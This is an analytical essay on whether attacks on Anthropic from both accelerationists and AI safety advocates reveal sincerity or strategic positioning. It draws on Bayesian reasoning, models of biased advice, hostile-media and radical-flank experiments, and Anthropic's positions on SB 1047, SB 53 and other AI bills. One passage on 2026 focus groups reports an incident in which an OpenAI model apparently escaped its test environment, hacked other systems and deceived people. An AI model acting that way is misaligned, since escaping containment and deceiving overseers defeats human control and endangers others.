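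A "strategic" company here is one that chose its position for gain. Someone who thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic starts with odds of 1 to 1. Suppose the probability that both camps attack is 90% for a sincere company and 85% for a strategic one. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Attacks from both camps would then move the odds to 1.06 to 1 and raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 51.4%. A skeptic who started at 20% would end at 20.9%.

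These probabilities are illustrative, and a defender of Anthropic could dispute the 85% by arguing that a strategic company would avoid making an enemy of the White House and would try to please at least one camp. If such a company had only a 45% chance of provoking both camps, the ratio would be 2, and two-sided criticism would raise belief in sincerity from 50% to 67%.

But a strategic company might care less about avoiding quarrels than about impressing customers, recruits and legislators who like moderation. It might welcome both attacks if enough people took them as proof of honesty, and the ratio could then fall below 1. Unless someone can show which strategy is more common, there is little reason to put the ratio far from 1.

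Repeated attacks are weaker evidence of sincerity than their number suggests. Ten independent attacks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 64%. But the attacks aren't independent, because once a critic has objected to AI regulation in general, anyone can predict their later complaints, whatever the company's motives.

Other observations would distinguish much better between the two hypotheses. The probabilities in this table are again illustrative, and each row starts from an even chance that the company is sincere.

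| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps attack the company | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The company backs a rule that costs it heavily and spares its rivals | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| A memo surfaces in which staff choose a clause to hurt rivals | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |
| No such memo surfaces | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 55% |

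Backing the expensive rule would be a costly signal, one that an insincere company would find too expensive to copy. The memo would be strong evidence of insincerity. Its absence is weak evidence of sincerity, because a strategic company could usually keep such a memo private.

### What a biased critic can still teach

Criticism from a biased source can still be useful. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and argued that an adviser's bias can be an advantage. If an adviser who usually favors a policy opposes it, the leader learns something about its dangers that a neutral adviser's objection could not reveal.

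*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model. In their version, a policymaker must accept or reject a project. Rejecting it is worth 0 to her. Accepting it is worth *p* + *u*, where *p* is her own leaning and *u* is an amount she doesn't know, equally likely to be anywhere between −*t* and *t*. Her adviser knows *u* but has a different leaning, *a*. He recommends the project if *a* + *u* is at least 0 and objects otherwise.

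Let *t* be 10 and *p* be 2, so that the policymaker mildly favors the project and would go ahead without advice. Two possible advisers would affect her very differently:

- A hostile adviser with a leaning of −8 objects whenever *u* is below 8, which happens 90% of the time. His objection tells her only that *u* is somewhere between −10 and 8, with an average of −1. The project is still worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her, so she ignores him.
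- An enthusiast with a leaning of 6 objects only when *u* is below −6, which happens 20% of the time. His objection tells her that *u* is between −10 and −6, with an average of −8. The project is now worth 2 − 8 = −6 to her, and she drops it.

In general, the policymaker ignores objections from any adviser whose leaning is below 2*p* − *t*, which is −6 in this example.

The same reasoning applies if the project is a new AI rule. An accelerationist who opposes nearly every such rule resembles the hostile adviser, and a legislator who knows this learns little from his opposition to one more. If he said that a particular rule would not harm startups, she should pay attention. She should also listen to a safety advocate who called a safety rule needlessly burdensome. But accelerationists and safety advocates usually make the complaints about Anthropic that one would expect from their leanings.

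Bias still makes advice less useful. In Letterie and Swank's model, the most useful adviser shares the policymaker's leaning exactly, because he recommends the project whenever she would want it if she knew the facts. Calvert found that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational person should even practice "selective exposure", favoring sources that lean her own way. People in each camp may therefore have good reason to listen mostly to critics from their own side.

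Voters seem to discount predictable advice, much as in these models. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 elections to compare the voting plans of readers interviewed before their newspaper endorsed a presidential candidate with those of different readers interviewed afterward. Endorsements of the Democrat had less influence when they came from left-leaning papers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and endorsements of the Republican had less influence when they came from right-leaning papers than from neutral or left-leaning ones. Unsurprising endorsements changed voter preference by less than 1%, and surprising ones by up to 3%, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008). The study doesn't show that the surprising endorsements were wiser, because it measured only their influence.

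### What opposed critics add to each other

A legislator can listen to both camps instead of choosing one. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. The experts know the facts but may distort them. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if the experts lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. Even with opposed experts, the decision maker can learn everything they know only in a longer debate where they can rebut each other, not from one statement each.

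A second accelerationist who repeats David Sacks's complaint therefore adds little, but a safety advocate's reply to it could add a lot. That would require the camps to engage with each other's arguments, which they seldom do, and to know the facts in dispute. Startup investors may know what a rule would cost a small company, and safety researchers may know which dangers it would not address. But neither group has special access to Dario Amodei's motives, so a debate between them can't establish what those motives are.

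Opposed critics may also search harder than a neutral person would. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a reason why a decision maker might hire two partisans instead of one impartial investigator, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the argument through the investigator's pay. Decisions are easier to verify than the quality of evidence, so his pay has to depend on the decision. Suppose he earns a fee only if his findings change the status quo. Once he has found a strong argument for one side, an equally strong argument for the other would cancel it and lose him the fee. If a further search had a 50% chance of finding one, it would halve his chance of being paid, so he stops looking. Two advocates who each earn a fee if their own side wins don't have this problem.

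Arguments over AI bills can work like a trial, with a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. Few neutral people would read a bill's definitions closely enough to find every cost to a startup and every loophole for a large developer. Accelerationists have a reason to look for the costs and safety advocates for the loopholes, so together they may find more than a neutral reader would, even if nobody in either camp is fair-minded.

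The order in which people argue also matters. Beniers and colleagues note that in most European countries, spending ministries first make the case for money, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Because the finance ministry goes second, the government can reward it for challenging the specific case the spending ministry made. Critics of a published bill similarly have a definite text to attack, while complaints about a company's general attitude tend to be vaguer.

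The evidence critics fail to produce can also be informative. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Milgrom and Roberts in which interested parties can conceal evidence but can't falsify it. A sophisticated listener who understands the parties' motives draws conclusions from what they leave out. Accelerationists have a strong reason to name any startup that closed because of a law Anthropic backed. If they can't name one after the law has been in force for some years, there probably aren't many. Their failure to produce a damning memo is much weaker evidence, because the memo would be in Anthropic's files.

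### Which complaints carry information

"Regulatory capture" and "too weak" are verdicts that sum up a whole set of policies and leave out most of what the critic knows. Gentzkow and colleagues treat newspaper endorsements as the same kind of summary. They also point out that a sophisticated reader can sometimes correct for a bias. If a critic always describes rules as 3 points stricter than they are, a reader who knows this can subtract 3, but most people who read a critic's posts have no way of knowing the size of the bias.

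Readers don't need to know how biased a critic is if the complaint is specific enough to check. Anyone can compare the claim that SB 53 burdens small startups with the law's revenue threshold. A safety advocate's claim that a federal clause would override a particular state law is just as easy to test. If the clause would override the law, the advocate's bias doesn't matter to that claim, though the advocate's values still matter in judging whether the override would be bad.

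When nobody can check a complaint, its source matters more. Joe Lonsdale has a stake in Anthropic and might profit from an oligopoly, so his warning about one deserves more weight than the same warning from an investor in a rival. It still isn't decisive, because money is only one source of bias. A person who distrusts regulation in general might give the same warning whatever shares he owned.

How critics react to the company's answers is also informative. In the strictness model, advocates who want 9 attack a company at 4, and they keep attacking if it moves to 6, because it is still too far away. A critic who objected only to one clause would stop once the company removed it. The accelerationists kept up their accusation after Amodei's answer about startups, though they shifted its subject to open models and federal approval. A wide gap between the two sides' positions would produce this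 persistence, but so would real faults in Anthropic's newer proposals, and telling the difference requires reading the proposals.

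## Experiments on partisan judgment and on attacks from both flanks

Critics in the strictness-scale model know where a company stands, but real critics may misjudge its position. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how partisans see what they criticize and how criticism affects its target's reputation. They studied television news, protest groups, newspapers and chatbots, mostly with students or members of the public. Their experiments can help explain how a company comes to look biased and what it might gain by looking moderate, but not why Anthropic's leaders chose their policies.

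### How opposed partisans judge the same thing

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and American television journalists asked how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments from this coverage, totaling 36 minutes. Of the students, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed. Each partisan group thought the coverage favored the other side.

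| What the students judged | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

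The two groups of students counted different numbers of favorable references, so they disagreed partly about what they had watched. But they still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for those differences. Someone who is sure that one side is guilty will find a balanced report too kind to that side, even if he remembers the report accurately.

This is close to the baseline reading of the attacks on Anthropic. The students' faulty counts also suggest that accelerationists may see a rule such as SB 53 as stricter than it is, and safety advocates may see it as weaker.

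The students' guesses about the editors are the result most relevant to Anthropic. After watching the same tape, pro-Arab students concluded that the editors personally favored Israel, while pro-Israeli students concluded that the editors were somewhat against it. The students' dissatisfaction with the coverage seems to have shaped their view of the editors. Anthropic's critics could be reasoning in the same way, so their confidence about its motives is poor evidence of its actual motives.

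The study doesn't show that both groups were wrong, because Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness. The neutral students' average rating was closer to that of the pro-Israeli group, though neutral students who knew more about the conflict came out about midway between the two groups. The partisans' complaints contradicted each other, since the coverage could not be biased both for and against Israel overall, but the two capture charges against Anthropic need not.

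In both partisan groups, students who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they noticed more of what the programs had left out. People who follow AI policy closely may therefore be especially likely to find Anthropic's position unfair to their side.

How strongly people feel may also affect whether they see hostile bias. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 registered voters, and 66% said that the media had generally been fair. Among those who did see bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but by then few of the participants cared much about either man. Vallone and colleagues also noted that satisfied partisans seldom write in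 to say so. Public complaints about Anthropic may likewise make objections in each camp look more common than they are, because an accelerationist who accepts SB 53 has little reason to post about it.

Later studies have found the same pattern, now known as the hostile media effect, on many other subjects. According to Krismer's *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), Hansen and Kim combined 34 of these studies in 2011 and found an average correlation of .296 (95% confidence interval .223 to .367). Krismer criticized their statistical methods and objected to including surveys, because the coverage that people had in mind might really have been biased. His own analysis, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, included only experiments in which both sides judged the same material. Across 46 results from 23 studies, the opposed groups' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations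 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93).

The two estimates are closer than they look, since a correlation of .296 corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations between groups of equal size. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.67 standard deviations means that the ratings of two people picked at random, one from each side, will differ in the expected direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if partisanship made no difference. Hansen and Kim found that the effect grew as people became more involved with a topic, but Krismer found no significant effect of involvement.

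The effect also occurs when the material isn't neutral. Krismer describes a relative version in which both sides agree about which way a report leans, but each still finds it more hostile to its own view than the other side does. This version fits Anthropic better than the original experiment does, because the company openly campaigns for regulation. Safety advocates can accept that it wants more rules than most of its rivals do and still think it leans too far towards industry.

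### Whether extreme allies make a group look moderate

The positioning reading holds only if standing in the middle brings some reward. That reward could come from the radical flank effect, in which a moderate group gains support because a more extreme group in the same movement makes it look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this effect in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

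In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied at random. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones.

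The second experiment asked 1,656 participants about climate groups. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when another group used radical tactics and 69.3 when that group used peaceful ones. In both experiments the gain in support was about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of Krismer's estimate for the hostile media effect. Participants seem to have identified more with the moderate group because it looked less extreme by contrast.

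Radical aims did not significantly raise support for the moderate group in either experiment, although in the first they made people identify with it somewhat more. This counts against the view that Anthropic benefits from the presence of more radical safety advocates, because they differ from the company mainly in the rules they want, and a demand for a much stricter law is at most a radical aim. Legislators might respond differently from the public, though, because they have to choose between actual bills and may find the milder one easier to vote for.

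Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored a contrast between the two groups, since participants read about them in quick succession. Other results are mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments, one on a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 participants) and one on an American movement against fracking (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British case, but in the American case they instead found a fall in support for the radicals.

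The effect may also depend on whether the public sees the moderates and the radicals as separate. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a movement's opponents could weaken or even reverse the benefit by persuading people that the two are one group. Sriram Krishnan's phrase "AI safety industrial complex" similarly groups Anthropic with safety advocates, whereas the advocates' attacks on the company make the two easier to tell apart. If the idea is right, the accelerationists' attacks would reduce the benefit Anthropic gets from the advocates' attacks, but nobody has tested this on AI companies.

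### What an attack does to its target

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust an organization more when they learn that both sides criticize it. In the closest studies, each participant saw only one critic.

*Attacking the Gatekeepers* (van Erkel and Soontjens, 2022) asked 344 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, which political party they liked most and which they liked least. Most then saw an invented tweet in which one of those two parties accused the public broadcaster of either political bias or inaccuracy, while a control group saw no tweet. Participants rated how the broadcaster treated their favorite party, from 0 for very disadvantaged to 10 for very advantaged. The average was 4.51 in the control group and 4.07 among people who saw their favorite party accuse the broadcaster of bias.

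The same accusation from a disliked party had no detectable effect, and none of the tweets changed how much people trusted the broadcaster. The experiment therefore gives Anthropic's defenders no evidence that an attack from the other side works as a recommendation. But each group had only about 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Van Erkel and Soontjens describe an earlier American experiment in which participants came to see the Los Angeles Times as more liberal when John McCain accused it of liberal bias, and as more conservative when Barack Obama accused it of conservative bias. But the accusations seem to have worked only on people who shared the critic's politics. Hearing both might therefore leave Republicans believing McCain and Democrats believing Obama, rather than persuading either group that the paper was balanced.

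Attacks can also lower trust among people outside the attacker's party. Archer and Peterson (2025), in *The Fragility of the Local News Trust Advantage*, showed people a Republican politician's attack on a local newspaper. Trust in the paper fell most among Republicans, but it fell among Democrats and independents too. The experiment had 3,653 participants, according to Rice University's *Caught in the crossfire*, so it could detect effects that the Belgian one might have missed. Archer and Peterson did not test a Democratic critic, but according to PsyPost's *New study shows local news is vulnerable to partisan attacks*, they thought one would probably lower trust too. If they are right, a newspaper attacked by both parties would probably lose trust on both sides instead of gaining a reputation for balance.

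There is better evidence that organizations benefit from looking balanced than from being attacked. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*, Democrats and Republicans both had much less trust in a news outlet whose staff came mostly from the other party. Neither group trusted an outlet dominated by its own party any more than a balanced one. A company that wants customers and allies in both parties may likewise have an incentive to look balanced, as the positioning reading supposes, but it would have the same incentive if its moderate views were sincere.

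Accusations of partisanship can hurt AI products too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

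Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

Another group read that the model might have biases, in no particular direction, that AI companies try to correct. This did less harm than the claim that ChatGPT favored the opposing party, so being called generally flawed seems to hurt an AI product less than being accused of siding with opponents. But that message only loosely resembles criticism from both sides, in which each critic makes a definite accusation.

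### Whether people believe warnings from AI companies

Speakers who argue against their own interest can be unusually persuasive, much as surprising endorsements were in Knight and Chiang's study. A company that warns about its own product may seem to do the same, but only to listeners who think the warning hurts the company. David Sacks thinks Anthropic's warnings serve its interest, so to him they deserve no extra credit. Many people are already suspicious. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 27% of American adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

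No randomized experiment appears to have measured whether people discount an AI company's warnings because it profits from AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the nearest evidence, which comes from focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. In the first round, in July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

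For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The new script was much more persuasive, and participants no longer saw future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering". But Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the message. The improvement can't show that conservatives had rejected the first script because of who was speaking, since they may just have wanted an example.

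Participants in the first round also supported all six of the policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. These focus groups suggest that trying to frighten the public into accepting rules works badly on conservatives and may be unnecessary. That counts slightly against the charge that Anthropic's leaders issue warnings for this purpose. But companies sometimes pursue strategies that don't work, and Amodei's warnings also reach officials, customers and possible recruits, none of whom Engagious set out to test.

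## Bills Anthropic backed, amended or fought, 2024 to mid-2026

Anthropic's positions on bills are better evidence of what it wants than the public's reaction to its warnings is, because the company put many of its requests in writing. It often asked for less regulation than a bill proposed but more than existing law required. A safety advocate who compared a letter with the bill could therefore call Anthropic an opponent of regulation, while an accelerationist who compared the same letter with existing law could call it a promoter of regulation.

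### What SB 1047 required and what Anthropic wanted removed

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, which California's legislature considered in 2024. It covered only AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut the models down in an emergency (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). The bill also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue for large penalties before anyone was harmed. An analysis for the California State Assembly proposed adding outside audits from 2028.

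Accelerationists attacked SB 1047 early. Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He pointed out that nobody had settled whether training costs included salaries, data or earlier trial runs, and he expected big companies' lawyers to shape the definitions. He also expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over the computing threshold. But the bill covered only models that met both the computing and cost thresholds, so a model that became cheap to train would have dropped out. Midha did not mention Anthropic. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", a standard that almost any law Anthropic might support would fail.

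On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the current bill but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core". Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but the state would not decide what went into the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that AI developers have a duty that other manufacturers lack, because they can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine.

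Anthropic also argued against the state setting the details on practical grounds, because an agency that had never built a frontier model might write burdensome rules that did nothing for safety. Anthropic's own RSP, the first policy of its kind, was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. The argument is reasonable, though almost any young industry could use it against its regulator.

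The proposal dismayed safety advocates. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Vox that preventing enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". He was only partly right, because Anthropic would still have let the state act before any harm if a developer had no plan, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. But the state could not have objected to a plan for being weak, as if a drug company had to run the trials it promised but could decide what to promise.

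Wiener told Lovely that his team felt positive about the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, though he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that on August 15 the appropriations committee passed the bill with significant amendments. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. Anthropic later named the requests that legislators had rejected.

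| What Anthropic asked for | What the amendments did |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, but kept court orders available |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved its main duties to an existing agency, which would write binding rules for auditors |
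| Make the quality of a safety plan count in deciding liability | Adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Drop perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more, on adapting a model | Exempted spending below $10 million |
| Stop using deletion of a model as a remedy | Removed the explicit mention of deletion |
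| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Eased the duties of contractors only |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Kept the checks |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Kept the short deadline |

The amended bill was less strict than Anthropic's version in one respect. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to punish a developer for lying about its safety plan, even if the developer caused no harm or imminent risk. Under the amended bill, that developer might have faced a court order but not a civil penalty.

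### Cautious support and the veto

In an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Dario Amodei described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). By a simple count Anthropic did better than that, getting about half of the ten changes in full and three more in part, but the changes were not equally important. The new text kept mandatory audits, and Anthropic worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", which could bring back the detailed supervision it had tried to remove.

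Amodei thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He called the burden feasible for companies like his and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. People still dispute whether this amounted to support. The July letter's heading included the words "support if amended", but the August letter's heading gave only the bill's number and author, and Amodei did not write anywhere in the August letter that Anthropic supported the bill. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on interviews with anonymous supporters of the bill, generously counted Anthropic as a supporter that had "dithered" until the sponsors took its feedback into account.

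The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. According to the same post, Californians favored it 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought strict standards should depend on whether a system was used in risky settings. The size threshold he objected to protected startups, and neither camp had asked him to remove it.

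Supporters of SB 1047 blamed the veto on rich allies of the governor, and they listed Reid Hoffman among the bill's influential opponents. Elon Musk had endorsed the bill in 2024, and his company xAI had supported it. A year later, Hoffman defended Anthropic in a quarrel with David Sacks, and Musk sided with Sacks. Nobody could have predicted either man's view of Anthropic from his position on the bill.

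### Amodei's account of the fight

Amodei gave his account of SB 1047 in a December 2026 post on X, answering a safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of lobbying inconsistently with its public positions. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) contains a full Chinese translation. Amodei wrote that he had concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one big AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He wrote that all of the big companies hated the bill, and he did not count Anthropic as big at the time. He therefore looked for a compromise, spent hours a day on the text for several weeks, and wrote most of the amendment letter himself. He also read public choice economics, the field to which George Stigler's theory belongs, and decided that capture was real in some industries but that the critics' application of it to AI mostly made no sense.

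By his account, he nearly persuaded other companies to soften their opposition, but they found even the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published its cautious letter, and he phoned the governor to repeat its position. He wrote that the company "got attacked by both sides" for this. An investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. The attacks from safety advocates surprised him more, and he thought many of the advocates didn't understand how weak the bill's political position was.

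The 2024 letters support part of this account. Anthropic argued in July that provisions outside the bill's core safety requirements had caused much of the opposition and that removing them would win more support, so Amodei did not invent the strategy afterward. But the company also objected to those provisions on their merits. It thought a new agency might get safety wrong, and would presumably have thought so even if the bill had been certain to pass. Amodei's emphasis on political feasibility makes the requests look more like reluctant concessions than they were.

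He correctly forecast the veto, which came with OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed to the bill. That fits his theory that the bill needed a big company's acquiescence, but it also means that weakening the text did not save it. A safety advocate can fairly reply that Anthropic never tried a plain endorsement. Some advocates also allege, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and relented only because its own staff objected. Anthropic's July promise of support is slight evidence against this, because legislators might have accepted every amendment. But they were unlikely to, and Anthropic had reserved the right to withhold its support if they accepted only some.

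The claim that both sides attacked Anthropic is better documented for safety advocates, who criticized the company by name and for what it had written, than for accelerationists. Midha made the accusation of capture against the bill, a month before Anthropic's letter, and only Amodei and the unnamed investor can confirm the threat. If the threat happened as Amodei described it, the investor wanted Anthropic to fight the bill harder, which gives little reason to think the investor saw the company as the bill's secret beneficiary.

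### The moratorium and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei attacked the proposal in the New York Times that June, and The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quoted him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He said its motives were understandable, since a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome, but he objected to stopping states from acting when there was no national plan. The Senate rejected the moratorium a few weeks later by such a wide margin that Anthropic's opposition is very unlikely to have decided the vote.

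Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is the best evidence from these years against the charge of corrosive capture, because a company that wanted only to escape regulation should have welcomed it. Sacks used the same facts to accuse Anthropic of pursuing regulation. He wrote of "Anthropic's agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", a remark that 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connected to the moratorium and to SB 53. He took as his baseline a country in which states left AI alone, but no rule required them to, and Anthropic was asking Congress to leave their powers as they were.

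Safety advocates disliked Amodei's statement in the same article that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency and avoid being too prescriptive. This was a retreat from July 2023, when he told the Senate that he wanted mandatory tests and audits at regular points during training, and standards that a model would have to pass before release. He may have changed his mind about what was wise or about what was possible, but in either case his critics were judging him by his own earlier position.

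New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that month. Like SB 1047, it required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Jack Clark objected on X that, among other things, the state might impose "multi-million dollar fines" for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill's defenders replied that it applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing, that courts reserve the largest fines for severe violations, and that New York's financial firms already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline the bill set for incidents.

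Clark objected that the law would hurt small companies, much as Sacks did four months later when he criticized Anthropic. Both objections can be answered in much the same way, by pointing to the law's threshold, as Amodei did when he defended SB 53. Clark's point has some merit, because a fine of several million dollars would hurt a young company that spends $100 million on computing more than it would hurt Google. But if that worry is a good reason to doubt RAISE, it is also a reason to take seriously the accelerationists' worry about mid-sized challengers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

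### SB 53

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice on AI, and Senator Scott Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, the largest developers must publish their safety protocols, report the most critical safety incidents and respect new protections for whistleblowers. A company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and the heaviest duties apply if its revenue also exceeds $500 million.

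Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, and praised Wiener for choosing disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic was the first major developer to do so, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

SB 53 closely matches what Anthropic had requested in 2024. It requires developers to publish a safety plan but does not dictate the plan's contents, and it creates no new agency to set standards. Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents, the same period Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. The main omission is the rule Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, under which a developer with a poor safety plan would share liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though this omission made it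 weaker than the company's own version of SB 1047.

In his December post, Amodei rejected the complaint that Anthropic had backed a watered-down law. He wrote that the company had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53, and that Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other big company would be neutral. He also wrote that Anthropic had said at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning. The claim about the draft is plausible, given that Anthropic had accepted liability in 2024. But Anthropic welcomed the lighter approach when it endorsed the bill, and Amodei did not publish the draft or say what was in it, so readers can't check whether it was stronger.

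Legislators weakened the bill late in the process. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, recent amendments had stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models. They had also made developers' risk assessments of models used only in-house confidential, with no public summary. The analysis does not identify who requested these changes. It lists Anthropic as a supporter, alongside labor and AI safety groups. TechNet, a trade group Anthropic had belonged to in 2024, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

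Three safety and progressive groups sponsored SB 53, so Anthropic was not its only backer. Critics who called the bill too weak and those who called it too strict were again comparing it with different baselines, and neither complaint shows whether Anthropic changed the outcome.

Leicht, an outside observer, argued in *Anthropic Against Itself* that SB 53's success was "somewhat politically overdetermined either way", meaning that it would probably have become law without Anthropic. If so, Sacks exaggerated the company's responsibility and Amodei exaggerated its usefulness. Leicht did think that Anthropic's middle position gives it influence, because people in politics privately reason that "if Anthropic is on board, it can't be that toxic". A company that wanted such influence would have a reason to stay somewhat stricter than its industry and somewhat milder than the safety groups. Leicht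 himself thought that Anthropic's people meant well, and he expected the middle position to lose its value as AI politics became more polarized.

### The state bills of 2026

Amodei wrote that the passage of SB 53 let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts proposal moved well beyond disclosure. It would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models posed catastrophic risks, and it put Anthropic at odds with other large technology firms, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

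Amodei claimed a larger role for Anthropic in Illinois, where he believed the company had been instrumental in passing SB 315, which he called the strongest AI law in the country. He did not say in the post what the company had added to the bill or whom it had persuaded, so the claim rests on his word. The claim also makes it awkward to deny capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires proof that an industry's action caused a change in policy, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that it did. Critics would still have to show that the law moved away from the public interest, which is hard to argue if it really is the strongest in the country and applies to Anthropic.

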